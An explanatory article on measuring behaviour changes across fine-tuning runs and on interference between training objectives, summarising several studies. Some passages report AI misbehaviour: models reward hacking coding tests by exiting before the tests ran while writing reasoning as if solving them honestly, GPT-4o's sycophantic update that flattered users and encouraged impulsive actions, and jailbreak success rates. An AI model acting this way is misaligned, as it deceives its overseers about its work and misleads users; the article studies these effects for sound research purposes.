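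Suppose a researcher prepares d versions of the training data, trains m models on each with different seeds, and tests every model on n new prompts. The variance of the average rate is then roughly

σ_data² / d + σ_seed² / (d × m) + p(1 − p) / (d × m × n)

where p is the behaviour rate, and σ_data and σ_seed are the standard deviations that come from changing the data and the seed. More prompts shrink only the last term. More seeds shrink the last two, and only new versions of the data shrink all three. The same reasoning applies to changes in the recipe.

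### Five runs of one fine-tune

Suppose a model shows a behaviour on 12% of prompts, and a researcher fine-tunes it five times with different seeds. Tested on 1,000 prompts each, the five fine-tuned models show the behaviour on 4%, 6%, 9%, 11% and 15%. If the researcher had trained only the first model, the drop would look conclusive, because the sampling error on its 4% is about 1.2 percentage points either way.

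The five rates have a mean of 9% and a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The 95% interval for the mean of m runs is

mean ± t × s / √m

where s is the standard deviation across runs, and t is a multiplier that is larger when there are few runs to estimate s from. For five runs t is 2.78, which gives an interval of about 3.7% to 14.3%. This includes 12%, so the five runs are compatible with no average change.

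| Calculation | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| The 4% run alone | 2.8% to 5.2% |
| All 5,000 responses pooled | 8.2% to 9.8% |
| Mean of the five runs | 3.7% to 14.3% |
| Mean of the five runs, with unlimited prompts | 3.8% to 14.2% |
| The next single run | 0% to 22% |

Pooling gives a misleadingly narrow interval because it treats 5,000 responses from five models as if they came from 5,000 separate models. Sampling accounts for only about 4% of the variance between the five rates, so even unlimited prompts would hardly narrow the interval for the mean. More runs would narrow it, and if the mean and spread stayed the same, it would exclude 12% after eleven runs.

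The last row is for a developer who plans to train one more model and release it. A single model's rate varies more than the average does, so its interval, mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/m), is wider. Both formulas assume that rates across runs roughly follow a bell curve.

The starting model is fixed, so its measured rate has only sampling error. A matched control is also trained, so it needs repeated runs too.

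### A safety loss that repeated but varied in size

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how much a loss of safety depends on the seed. They removed safety-related questions from two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on each. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. With some control runs, this gave 150 checkpoints. The harmfulness score is the share of SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfils.

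Harmfulness rose substantially in all four combinations, but the size of the rise varied. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly, the score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. The first model still declined about 27% of the requests, and the second only 18%.

Part of that difference comes from sampling, because the models wrote these responses at a temperature of 0.7, which makes their output random. With 440 requests, sampling alone would spread the scores of five identical models over at most about 4.6 points on average. The actual spread was about twice that, but it was the widest of many in the study, so it was probably large partly by luck. The scores also varied somewhat at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely token and only training can cause a difference.

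Smaller effects were less reliable. The Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who used only one seed could have concluded the opposite.

In the control runs, Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on the same questions but with answers it had written itself. The resulting models were much less harmful than those trained on the original answers. After one pass through the Dolly questions, they were safer than the starting model, but after more passes they were slightly less safe than it.

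Repeating a run with new seeds does not test the effect of choices like these. In the runs on the original datasets, harmfulness rose or stayed level as training continued, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who used other datasets and partly different models, usually saw safety recover after the second pass.

### An accuracy loss in one run out of three

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. For weeks they compared datasets and training schedules by accuracy on a 1,000-question test. They then trained one version of Qwen3.6-35B three times, changing only the seed. The three resulting models answered the same questions and always chose their most likely token, so the differences in the table come from training.

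| Seed | Average accuracy | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 35.6% | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4% | 54.0% | 3% |

The starting model's average accuracy was 77.2%, so two runs lost about a point and the third lost 8.5 points. A researcher who had run only seed 43 would probably have concluded that learning to reason in Greek damages a model's logic, while one who had run only seed 44 would have found almost no loss.

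The standard deviation across the three runs was 4.4 points. The gap between the best and worst seeds was larger than every difference between datasets and schedules that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had been interpreting, which overturned five conclusions they had already written down. They calculate that, with this much variation, detecting a difference of 6.3 points between two recipes would take about 11 runs of each, and detecting 3.2 points would take about 40. These numbers are rough because three runs give an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

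Kirouane and Petrocheilos apply the same caution to a drop in the model they released. On a larger test of 5,156 questions, the released model scored 73.7%, compared with 80.6% for the starting model. The sampling error on the released model's score is only about 1.2 points, so the loss is real for that model. They still do not attribute the loss to the recipe, because it comes from a single run and is smaller than the gap between seeds.

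The language of the reasoning was far more stable. The starting model had not reasoned in Greek on any of 1,000 questions, and after training the reasoning was in Greek with all three seeds. This is partly a ceiling effect, since a behaviour at its maximum has little room to vary. But the length of the reasoning, which has no such ceiling, also stayed between 132 and 152 words. Other behaviours varied more. The share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%, so someone who trained the model only once could conclude either that its ability to follow this instruction was intact or that training had badly damaged it.

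### A result that needed fifteen runs

One accuracy effect in the Greek study did repeat across training runs. All fifteen independently trained models learned from reasoning examples, and nine then went through a second phase that added about 59,000 ordinary conversations. A single comparison favoured the reasoning-only model by 6.3 points, which is within the variation between seeds. But the six reasoning-only models averaged 73.6% and the other nine averaged 66.7%, and the reasoning-only model scored higher in 52 of the 54 possible pairings.

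A permutation test measures how often random labels would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. There are 5,005 ways to divide fifteen runs into groups of six and nine, and the reported p-value of 0.0008 means that about four of them produce such a difference. The test uses one number per run, so adding questions to the benchmark could not inflate the evidence.

The researchers had not planned this comparison, which weakens it. The models came from different stages of the project and were trained on different versions of the data. When the test shuffles labels only among models trained on the same version, just 16 arrangements are possible and the p-value rises to 0.125. The lowest possible p-value was 0.0625, so this stricter test was very unlikely to settle the question.

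Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute part of the accuracy loss to format, because models that went through the second phase omitted the requested final line in 33% to 40% of answers. They give a range of 2% to 12% for reasoning-only models, but the reasoning-only run with seed 43 omitted the line in 41% of answers. The second phase may make this failure more common, but it is not the only cause.

### Document fine-tunes that agreed

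Some fine-tunes vary less than this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents about who prefers which coding style. In one setting, the documents claimed that one party wanted programmers to build lists with comprehensions, a compact kind of Python expression, and another wanted loops. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b five times in this setting and measured how often it used comprehensions.

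The five rates ranged from 82% to 88% at an intermediate checkpoint and from 82% to 86% at the end. Each rate came from only 200 to 245 usable responses. With samples that small, five identical models would typically differ by up to about 6 points, so sampling alone could explain the entire spread. Any variation from training was too small for this test to detect.

All the runs drew their documents from the same pool, and any two shared 81% to 84% of them. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat the spread across runs as a lower bound on the spread across fully independent runs. The runs also used an earlier recipe than the one behind the paper's main results.

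The contrast with the Greek study may arise because training produces its intended results more consistently than its side effects. The intended coding preference and Greek reasoning were stable, while the size of the unintended losses in accuracy, formatting and safety depended more on the seed. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and the studies differ in many other ways. If it is right, measuring unintended suppression takes more repeated runs than measuring the behaviour that the training was meant to teach.

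An estimate of seed variation from one behaviour may not hold for another. Højmark and colleagues also trained an early checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 on documents about honesty. Some documents claimed that the system grading the model rewards honesty, others that it rewards finishing the task. The model broke promises less often after training on either version, at final rates of 24% and 40%. The researchers suspect that the documents simply made honesty more salient. The 16-point gap between the versions is large compared with the 4 to 6 points in the repeated runs, but those runs used a different model and measured coding style, so they are weak evidence of how much promise-breaking varies between seeds.

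### Separating the seed from the starting model

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) examined 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. They scored each bias from −1 to 1 by comparing a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to a prompt designed to trigger the bias. They fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with three seeds each.

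Bias scores varied slightly more across seeds than measures of abilities such as factual knowledge. The researchers classed each bias as positive, negative or neutral based on the result from most of the three seeds. This reduces the influence of one odd run, but a majority is weak evidence because at least two of three seeds must agree if a score can only be positive or negative.

The researchers also swapped the datasets, training each model on the other's instruction data. Bias scores were more alike among models that shared a pretrained base model than among models that shared instruction data. Seeds changed the scores somewhat, but the base model was the main influence.

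On one measure of whether a model lets its beliefs affect its logic, OLmo's original instruction-tuned version scored −0.32, down from 0.04 before tuning, while T5's scored 0.50, up from −0.03. The two versions were also trained on different data, so the comparison alone doesn't identify the cause. But a researcher who repeated only the OLMo fine-tune, however many times, would have had no reason to expect the opposite change in T5.

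### What a single RL run can show

Fraser and colleagues note that researchers usually run each fine-tuning experiment only once because computing costs are high. The Greek study's RL experiments also had one run per condition. Kirouane and Petrocheilos started from their released Qwen model and trained four copies with the same seed and data order. Three received a reward that included points for the requested answer format, and the fourth received random rewards.

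The released model had omitted the requested final line in 24.1% of answers. After training, the three rewarded copies omitted it in 2.5%, 5.6% and 2.8%, and the control, which received random rewards, in 22.1%. All three rewarded copies improved while the control barely changed. This is more convincing than a single change of about 20 points, which would be weak evidence given how much this behaviour had varied between seeds in SFT. However, the copies shared a seed, so they are not independent repeats, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the results as existence proofs.

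They were stricter about accuracy. It rose by 3.3 to 3.5 points in the three rewarded copies, but they did not count this as a gain because they had decided before training not to claim any gain smaller than the 7.7-point range between seeds.

In their main experiment, Højmark and colleagues studied four checkpoints from one of o3's RL runs, which included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on documents about coding style and found that later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or developers. Each average came from 14 tests with about 1,800 responses each, and they calculated a probability of 1.000 that the grader's influence had grown in every comparison with another party.

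That probability accounts only for sampling uncertainty. All four checkpoints come from the same RL run, so the result is strong evidence of how that run changed o3 but provides little evidence of how often another run would do the same. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### When the average hides the change

Two runs can also have the same average rate but behave differently on individual prompts. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. In one task, WiC, the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Average accuracy was 68.4%, with a standard deviation across seeds of no more than about 3 points, yet two models with different seeds gave different answers to 21% of the questions on average.

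The same could happen with refusals. If two fine-tuned models each refuse 90 of the same 100 harmful requests, they may disagree on up to 20 of them. A developer who checked only the refusal rate would not know that retraining had changed which requests the model refuses. Zhou and colleagues studied classification with a much smaller model, so the amount of disagreement could be quite different for refusals in a current chat model.

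### What to report

A study should treat the training run as its unit of analysis, calculating one rate per run and basing the interval on the differences between those rates. It should analyse the runs of any matched control the same way.

Readers also need to see every run, including ones that went wrong. From the three Greek runs' mean accuracy of 73.8%, readers can't tell that two runs kept nearly all of their accuracy and the third lost 8.5 points. If researchers plan to exclude runs that become incoherent, they should set the rule for doing so before they look at the behaviour under study.

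Whether a rate fell and how far it fell need separate judgements. In the five-run example, four of the rates fell. If each run were equally likely to land above or below the starting rate, at least four of five would move in the same direction 37.5% of the time. All five would do so 6.25% of the time, and with six runs, all six would do so about 3% of the time. A researcher who counts only directions therefore needs at least six runs that all agree to meet the usual 5% threshold. The safety results from Fraser and colleagues are strong evidence of a drop, because the loss appeared in every combination of model and dataset, but they give a much less precise estimate of its size.

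A drop also needs to appear with a second model or dataset before anyone treats it as a general effect of the training. In the Greek study, leaving out ordinary conversations helped Qwen, but gpt-oss-20b scored 62.5% when trained only on reasoning and 68.1% when ordinary conversations were included. With one run of each, that reversal could be chance, but so far the benefit is established only for Qwen. The size of an effect may also differ between models even when its direction is the same. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests, and compared them with the originals. The average influence of the grader's supposed preference on one coding choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

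If the budget allows only a fixed number of runs, the average is most precise when every run uses both a new seed and a new version of the data. This is because the seed term in the variance formula depends on the total number of runs, d × m, while the data term depends only on d. However, the researcher then can't tell how much of the variation came from the seeds and how much from the data. Separating the two requires several seeds on at least some versions of the data.

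Even a second run of a large RL experiment may be too expensive. Researchers can still show that a drop occurred in the model they trained and use a control to look for the cause. They should state that their interval covers only the sampling of responses, and that they don't know how often the drop would recur if training were repeated.

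## Conflicts between objectives trained together

If a drop repeats across training runs, one possible cause is a second objective trained in the same runs. Developers usually want a model to be correct, brief, clear and safe, so they score each response on several objectives and use a weighted sum of the scores as the reward. The score on one objective can then fall while the total reward rises.

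### Gradient conflict

An objective's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights improves the objective fastest. Researchers often measure how well two objectives agree by the cosine of the angle between their gradients. If the cosine is positive, a small step along the first gradient also improves the second objective. If it is zero, the step leaves the second objective roughly unchanged. A negative cosine, called gradient conflict, means that the step makes the second objective worse.

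Conflict doesn't guarantee that either objective will fall, because the training step also includes the second objective's own gradient. If the step is w₁g₁ + w₂g₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on the two objectives, a small step lowers the second objective only if

cos(g₁, g₂) < −(w₂ × ‖g₂‖) / (w₁ × ‖g₁‖)

With equal weights and gradients of equal length, the right-hand side is −1, so neither objective can fall. If the first objective's weighted gradient is twice as long as the second's, the second objective falls whenever the cosine is below −0.5. If the cosine is zero or positive, a small enough step along the exact gradient can't lower either objective.

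### How a rewarded objective can fall

The same question has a simpler answer in terms of the responses themselves. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, analyse an idealized update that changes the probability of each response directly:

p_new(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(η × s(y))

Here s(y) is the combined score of response y and η is the step size. This has the same form as the KL-regularized optimum, with the current model as the reference. For small η, the mean reward on objective m changes by about

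η × Cov(r_m, s)

where r_m is a response's reward on that objective. The covariance is the mean of r_m × s minus the product of their means. It covers the model's own responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. An objective improves if the responses that do well on it also tend to have high combined scores, and gets worse if they tend to have low ones.

Suppose a model gives four responses to a prompt, each 25% of the time, and the first objective has 80% of the weight.

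| Response | First objective | Second objective | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C is the only response that satisfies the second objective. Its combined score is below the average of 0.45, so training makes it less likely. With a step size of 0.1, the first objective's mean reward rises from 0.5 to about 0.517, and the second's falls from 0.25 to about 0.244.

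For any weight w on the first objective, the covariance that decides the second objective's fate is

Cov(r₂, s) = w × (−0.125) + (1 − w) × 0.1875 = 0.1875 − 0.3125w

The first term comes from the negative covariance between the two objectives, and the second term comes from the variance of the second objective. The total is negative whenever w is above 0.6. At equal weights, both objectives improve even though the cosine between their gradients with respect to the four logits is −0.58.

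Lu and Jiang point out that the covariance can change sign during training because it depends on the model's current responses. In this example, a weight of 51% on the first objective initially raises the second objective's mean reward from 0.25 to about 0.30, while D loses probability to the other three responses. Once D is rare, C has the lowest score of the remaining responses, and repeated updates push the second objective's mean reward towards zero. The reward for an objective can therefore rise and then fall even when the weights on the objectives stay fixed.

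The rule also applies to behaviours that the reward doesn't score. If r_m is 1 for responses that show a behaviour and 0 for the rest, the mean of r_m is how often the behaviour occurs. Abstention, for example, has a negative covariance with a plain correctness reward, which is why RL on solvable problems makes it rarer.

### Accuracy against brevity and clarity

Lu and Jiang tested how often such losses occur in real training. They define cross-objective interference as an objective falling from its peak while at least one other objective improves. The fall must exceed both the typical step-to-step noise and 15% of the objective's range during training. They chose 15% after seeing that it separated their single-objective runs from their multi-objective ones, so the exact count of affected runs is weaker evidence than the size of the losses.

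Accuracy can fall from its peak without being suppressed. If a model starts at 2% accuracy, climbs to 50% and ends at 36%, interference has lowered its accuracy, but it still ends well above where it started.

The experiments covered nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the main one, on MATH-500, each response received three rewards of 0 or 1:

- accuracy, for a final answer that matches the reference
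- clarity, for a marked final answer and visible steps, such as a numbered list or words like "first" and "then"
- conciseness, for a response shorter than the average of all the responses so far in training

The researchers compared their own method, COVER, with nine existing ways of combining objectives, five of which combine the rewards and four the gradients. The simplest existing method, Linear, gives each reward the same fixed weight. Across the ten methods and three small models, 19 of 30 runs met the definition of interference, and accuracy was the objective that fell every time. Eighteen of those runs used the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only Linear caused interference.

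Some of the losses were also suppression. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 48% accuracy. Under nine of the ten methods, its accuracy peaked at 53% to 58% and then fell to between 38% and 46%. Among the larger models, accuracy fell from 50% to 38% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 74% to 51% in Ministral-8B, but in Qwen3-8B-Base it rose from 31% to 80% on one maths dataset and from 49% to 95% on another.

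RL can be unstable even with a single objective, so Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each reward alone as controls for the combined training. The figures are means over three seeds.

| Rewards used in training | Final accuracy | Fall from peak accuracy | Final length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 53.5% | 5.9 points | 505 |
| Clarity only | 13.4% | 34.9 points | 1,020 |
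| Conciseness only | 0% | 15.3 points | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 35.9% | 14.1 points | 113 |

Accuracy fell more than twice as far in combined training as in training on accuracy alone, and ended 17.6 points lower. This is good evidence that the other rewards caused most of the loss.

Conciseness is the most likely cause. The model trained on all three rewards wrote answers less than a quarter as long as the one trained on accuracy alone, which probably left too little room to work through the problem. Performance also fell as answers got shorter on other tasks. On MBPP, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4% as programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. On XSum, a summarization dataset, coverage of the reference summary fell from 24.1% to 5.4% as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Qwen3-8B also learned to write shorter answers, but it still used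 about 650 tokens, while the other four larger models ended up using about 100.

Every reward combination in the study included conciseness, so the results mostly concern how training for brevity harms other objectives. They do not establish whether honesty and helpfulness, for example, would interfere in the same way.

### What the gradients and covariances missed

The cosines between the objectives' gradients did not predict these losses. Lu and Jiang tracked the cosines during training in three models and found that they were mostly non-negative and moved towards zero. A developer who relied on gradient conflict to detect interference would have concluded that the objectives were compatible.

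Methods designed to manage conflicting gradients did not solve the problem either. MGDA is meant to find a step that improves every objective at once, but in a single run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the model's accuracy fell 42 points from its peak, the largest drop among the existing methods.

Covariance had mixed success. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, one reward was a crude measure of helpfulness that rises with word count up to 150 words. Its covariance with the combined score averaged close to zero and was negative for 42% of training prompts. Helpfulness ended 4 points lower than it started, while instruction-following rose 19 points.

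But covariance did not predict the larger drops. The share of prompts with a negative covariance was close to zero for accuracy on MATH-500 and the pass rate on MBPP, and 1.9% for coverage on XSum, yet all three measures fell substantially. Lu and Jiang explain that the rule describes a single small step and can't predict the result of a whole run.

That explanation is incomplete, because the objective would keep rising if the rule held at every step of a run and the covariance stayed positive. The rule must leave out something that matters, such as the size of real training steps, noise from judging each prompt on a few samples, or updates on one prompt that affect others through shared weights. The losses also come from test questions, while the covariances come from training prompts. The experiments don't separate these possibilities.

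Lu and Jiang offer a second explanation for the difference between models, based on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition:

½ × ‖∇V‖² ≥ μ × (V* − V)

V is the average combined reward, ∇V is its gradient and V* is the highest reward the model can reach. If μ is positive, the gradient can't vanish while V is below V*, so training shouldn't stall at a poor solution. In the analysis, μ is larger when the model already gives the best response a high probability, and when the gradients from that response's tokens reinforce one another. A model with a small μ might get stuck giving responses that satisfy only the easy objectives.

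This could explain why Qwen3 did better than Qwen2.5, but Lu and Jiang haven't tested it because calculating the relevant quantities for current language models would take too much computing power. A large μ would help the combined reward rise, but one objective could still fall.

### Raising the weight of a weak objective

COVER, the remedy that Lu and Jiang propose, tracks a moving average of the covariance between each objective's reward and the weight that training gives to each response. When an objective's average, c, is below a chosen target, COVER raises that objective's weight λ = exp(u) by the update

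u ← u + step size × max(0, target − c)

The update never lowers a weight, but an objective's share of the total weight shrinks when another objective's weight grows. The table shows the effect of the accuracy target on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, again averaged over three seeds.

| Target | Accuracy's final share of the weight | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as Linear) | 33% | 35.8% | 14.9 points | 95.9% |
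| 0.15 | 38% | 35.1% | 16.5 points | 97.9% |
| 0.20 | 46% | 38.9% | 12.8 points | 94.6% |
| 0.40 | 74% | 43.5% | 10.1 points | 85.9% |

The highest target recovered 7.7 points of accuracy but lowered conciseness by 10 points. In ordinary training, the covariance for accuracy lay between 0.05 and 0.16. At a target of 0.15, COVER could respond to the covariance's rises and falls, but it didn't help. At targets of 0.20 and above, the covariance never reached the target, so COVER raised accuracy's weight at every step. A fixed schedule that raised the weight at a similar pace might have worked just as well, and would be a useful control.

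COVER works best on gradual declines. It reduced the fall in MBPP's pass rate from 14.1 to 9.0 points, again with some loss of conciseness. It did not help coverage on XSum, which fell by nearly half within ten steps. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, only a target of 0.10 reliably reduced the loss of accuracy and kept the final result above Linear's.

### Conflict in part of the model

A cosine for the whole model can be close to zero even when the objectives conflict strongly in a few components. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, measured conflict separately for each attention head in three chat models. They compared the gradient for refusing harmful requests with the gradient for answering MMLU questions, and gave each head the score

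(1 − cosine) / 2 × S

where S is large if switching off the head changes general ability more than refusal. They then ran SFT on safety data, training either all heads or only a quarter of them. The table shows average scores on general and safety tests.

| Heads trained | Llama, general | Llama, safety | Qwen, general | Qwen, safety | Mistral, general | Mistral, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
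| None | 66.1 | 67.2 | 76.9 | 57.3 | 35.5 | 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 | 90.6 | 49.9 | 88.7 | 26.1 | 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 | 94.4 | 70.5 | 78.6 | 30.9 | 66.1 |
| Highest-scoring quarter | 56.0 | 91.8 | 54.8 | 77.3 | 19.3 | 70.2 |
| Lowest-scoring quarter | 61.3 | 92.6 | 73.3 | 81.5 | 32.5 | 65.1 |

Training the highest-scoring heads lowered Qwen's general ability by 22 points, while training the lowest-scoring ones lowered it by less than 4 and improved safety more. Both runs used the same number of heads and the same data, so the choice of heads caused the difference. In Mistral, however, training the lowest-scoring heads also improved safety less. For Llama, the number of heads trained mattered more than which ones, since training a random quarter did almost as badly as training the highest-scoring quarter but far better than training every head.

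These results show that damage can be local, but not that gradient conflict causes it. The score multiplies conflict by sensitivity, and changing the heads that matter most for general tasks might be risky regardless of the cosine between the gradients. Ranking the heads by the cosine alone would test this.

Objectives can also interfere with each other when the cosine similarity between their gradients is not negative. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, studied models that learn to answer questions by reasoning and searching for documents. In Qwen2.5-3B, gradients from reasoning tokens pointed in similar directions across different responses, as did gradients from search tokens, but the two kinds of gradient were nearly at right angles to each other.

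In theory, a small step along one of two perpendicular gradients neither helps nor harms the other objective. If the gradients have equal length and training takes a small step of fixed size along their average, both objectives improve, but more slowly than they would if trained alone. Each makes about 71% of the progress that a step of the same size along its own gradient would bring.

To measure the interaction on each question, Li and colleagues also trained versions that learned only from the reasoning tokens or only from the search tokens. Their measure reduces to

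λ = z_joint − z_reasoning − z_search + z_start

where each z is the log-odds that a version answers correctly. They found that λ was mostly negative, so joint training gained less than the two separate gains would add up to. This isn't necessarily a loss. If each skill alone raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, the sum predicts almost 99% for the joint model, so a result of 95% gives a negative λ even though the joint model is the best of the four. The negative values were concentrated on questions that each skill could already solve alone, which fits diminishing returns as well as interference.

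In a more convincing second experiment, Li and colleagues gave reasoning and search separate LoRA matrices and left the rest of the model unchanged. Average accuracy over seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 33.6% to 39.9% for the instruction-tuned model, and from 30.3% to 40.5% for the base model. A single set of LoRA matrices with the same total rank did about as well as ordinary joint training, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain. Sharing weights clearly lowered accuracy, but separate matrices also let the model compute differently for each kind of token, which could help even if the gradients didn't conflict.

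### Gradient projection

If one objective's gradient conflicts with another's, a trainer can remove the conflicting part before taking the step. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, do this while training reasoning models on safety and reasoning together. When the safety gradient g_s conflicts with the reasoning gradient g_r, they replace it with

g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) × g_r

and otherwise leave it alone. The result is the closest vector to the original safety gradient that doesn't point against reasoning.

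If the reasoning gradient is g_r = (1, 0) and the safety gradient is g_s = (−0.6, 0.8), their cosine is −0.6. Projection changes the safety gradient to (0, 0.8). A small step along it no longer harms reasoning, but it makes 64% as much progress on safety as a step along the original gradient. In general, projection keeps a fraction 1 − cos² of the safety progress, which is 19% at a cosine of −0.9.

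The guarantee holds to first order, meaning that it ignores effects proportional to η² and higher powers. Sun and colleagues bound the total loss of reasoning reward by

(L / 2) × Σ η_t² × ‖d_t‖²

where d_t is the combined update at step t and L limits how quickly the reasoning gradient can change. With a lower learning rate and proportionally more steps, the bound shrinks. In practice, trainers estimate both gradients from small batches, and optimizers such as Adam rescale the update, so the actual step may still harm reasoning slightly. The bound also covers only the reasoning objective, so another behaviour could fall freely.

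The method selects the reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety gradient, to preserve more of that gradient. Unfortunately, this leaves out the examples that the safety update is most likely to harm.

In a test on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, adding projection raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 93.1% and on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, from 32.5% to 33.7%. Safety scores improved too. But the starting model had scored 39.8% on LiveCodeBench, so the full procedure still lowered that score by about 6 points. Most of that drop came before projection began, when a short round of SFT lowered the score to 34.9%.

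A stricter version protects several abilities at once. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute gradients on small reference datasets for abilities such as reasoning, coding and truthfulness. They then remove the part of the safety gradient that lies in the space these gradients span. To first order, the resulting update leaves the losses on the reference data unchanged, but the method also loses any safety progress that would have lowered those losses.

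The method needs extra computation to refresh the reference gradients as they become outdated, and it protects only abilities represented in the reference data. Its developers don't claim that gradient interference explains every loss of ability in safety training. They list data choice, refusal calibration and optimizer settings among the other possible causes.

Projection would probably have done little to reduce the accuracy losses that Lu and Jiang found, because the version in *SAVeR²* acts only when the cosine is negative, and their cosine was seldom negative.

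### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Conflicts between rewards can also affect products in wide use. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

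OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

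The covariance rule helps to separate the two parts of this account. Suppose that sycophancy has a covariance of −0.04 with the primary reward and +0.06 with the ratings. If the ratings have a share w of the total weight, sycophancy changes in proportion to

(1 − w) × (−0.04) + w × 0.06 = −0.04 + 0.10w

Sycophancy rises once the ratings have more than 40% of the weight. A new reward that neither encouraged nor discouraged sycophancy would only weaken the primary reward, so sycophancy would still fall during training, but more slowly.

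Slower progress in reducing sycophancy could still produce a more sycophantic release. OpenAI describes post-training as starting from a pretrained base model, with SFT followed by RL. If the April update repeated the whole process, a weaker primary reward might have left the new model more sycophantic than the previous release, even if RL reduced sycophancy in both.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and several steps in it remain unproven. It hasn't published the weights of the rewards, the rates of sycophancy before and after the update, or the results of retraining without the user ratings. Without that last result, outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy compared with the other changes. OpenAI says that memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

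Before release, the results of OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests did not include one for sycophancy.

### The KL penalty and open reasoning

A KL penalty is another objective trained alongside the reward, and it may affect whether a model's written reasoning matches what it does. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute trained open models by RL on coding problems where the models could cheat, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they compared two runs of Olmo-7B that differed only in the penalty. The model cheated at similar rates in both, but with the penalty it more often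 reasoned as if it were solving the problem and then cheated, even though the prompt required its reasoning to be faithful to its output.

One possible reason is that the reward depended on the tests and the response format, so honest and misleading reasoning could receive the same reward. If the reference model is less likely to reason openly about cheating than to reason normally and then cheat, the KL penalty favours the latter. Golechha and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model but did not attribute it to the penalty, because they had run too few experiments and seeds. Preliminary follow-up runs with more seeds, and with a Qwen model, have since shown the same effect.

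## When a later training stage undoes an earlier one

Developers usually train a model in stages, each with its own objective. In joint training, conflicting objectives all contribute gradients at every step. When a later stage begins, the earlier objective is no longer part of the loss, so the model can lose what it learned without the loss going up. Even a slight conflict between the two objectives then worsens performance on the earlier one, because its gradient is no longer there to offset the later one's.

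### What can protect earlier training

The earlier behaviour may still survive if the later stage has a KL penalty, replays earlier data, or happens to train the same behaviour.

A KL penalty gives little protection on prompts it doesn't cover. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four harmless datasets, then tested it with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get harmful answers that a model would otherwise refuse to give. They report that a KL penalty slowed the rise in successful attacks during long training. But averaged over all training lengths, attacks on the model trained on GSM8K succeeded 11.5% of the time with the penalty and 8.5% with plain SFT. On the other three datasets, the two methods differed by less than one percentage point.

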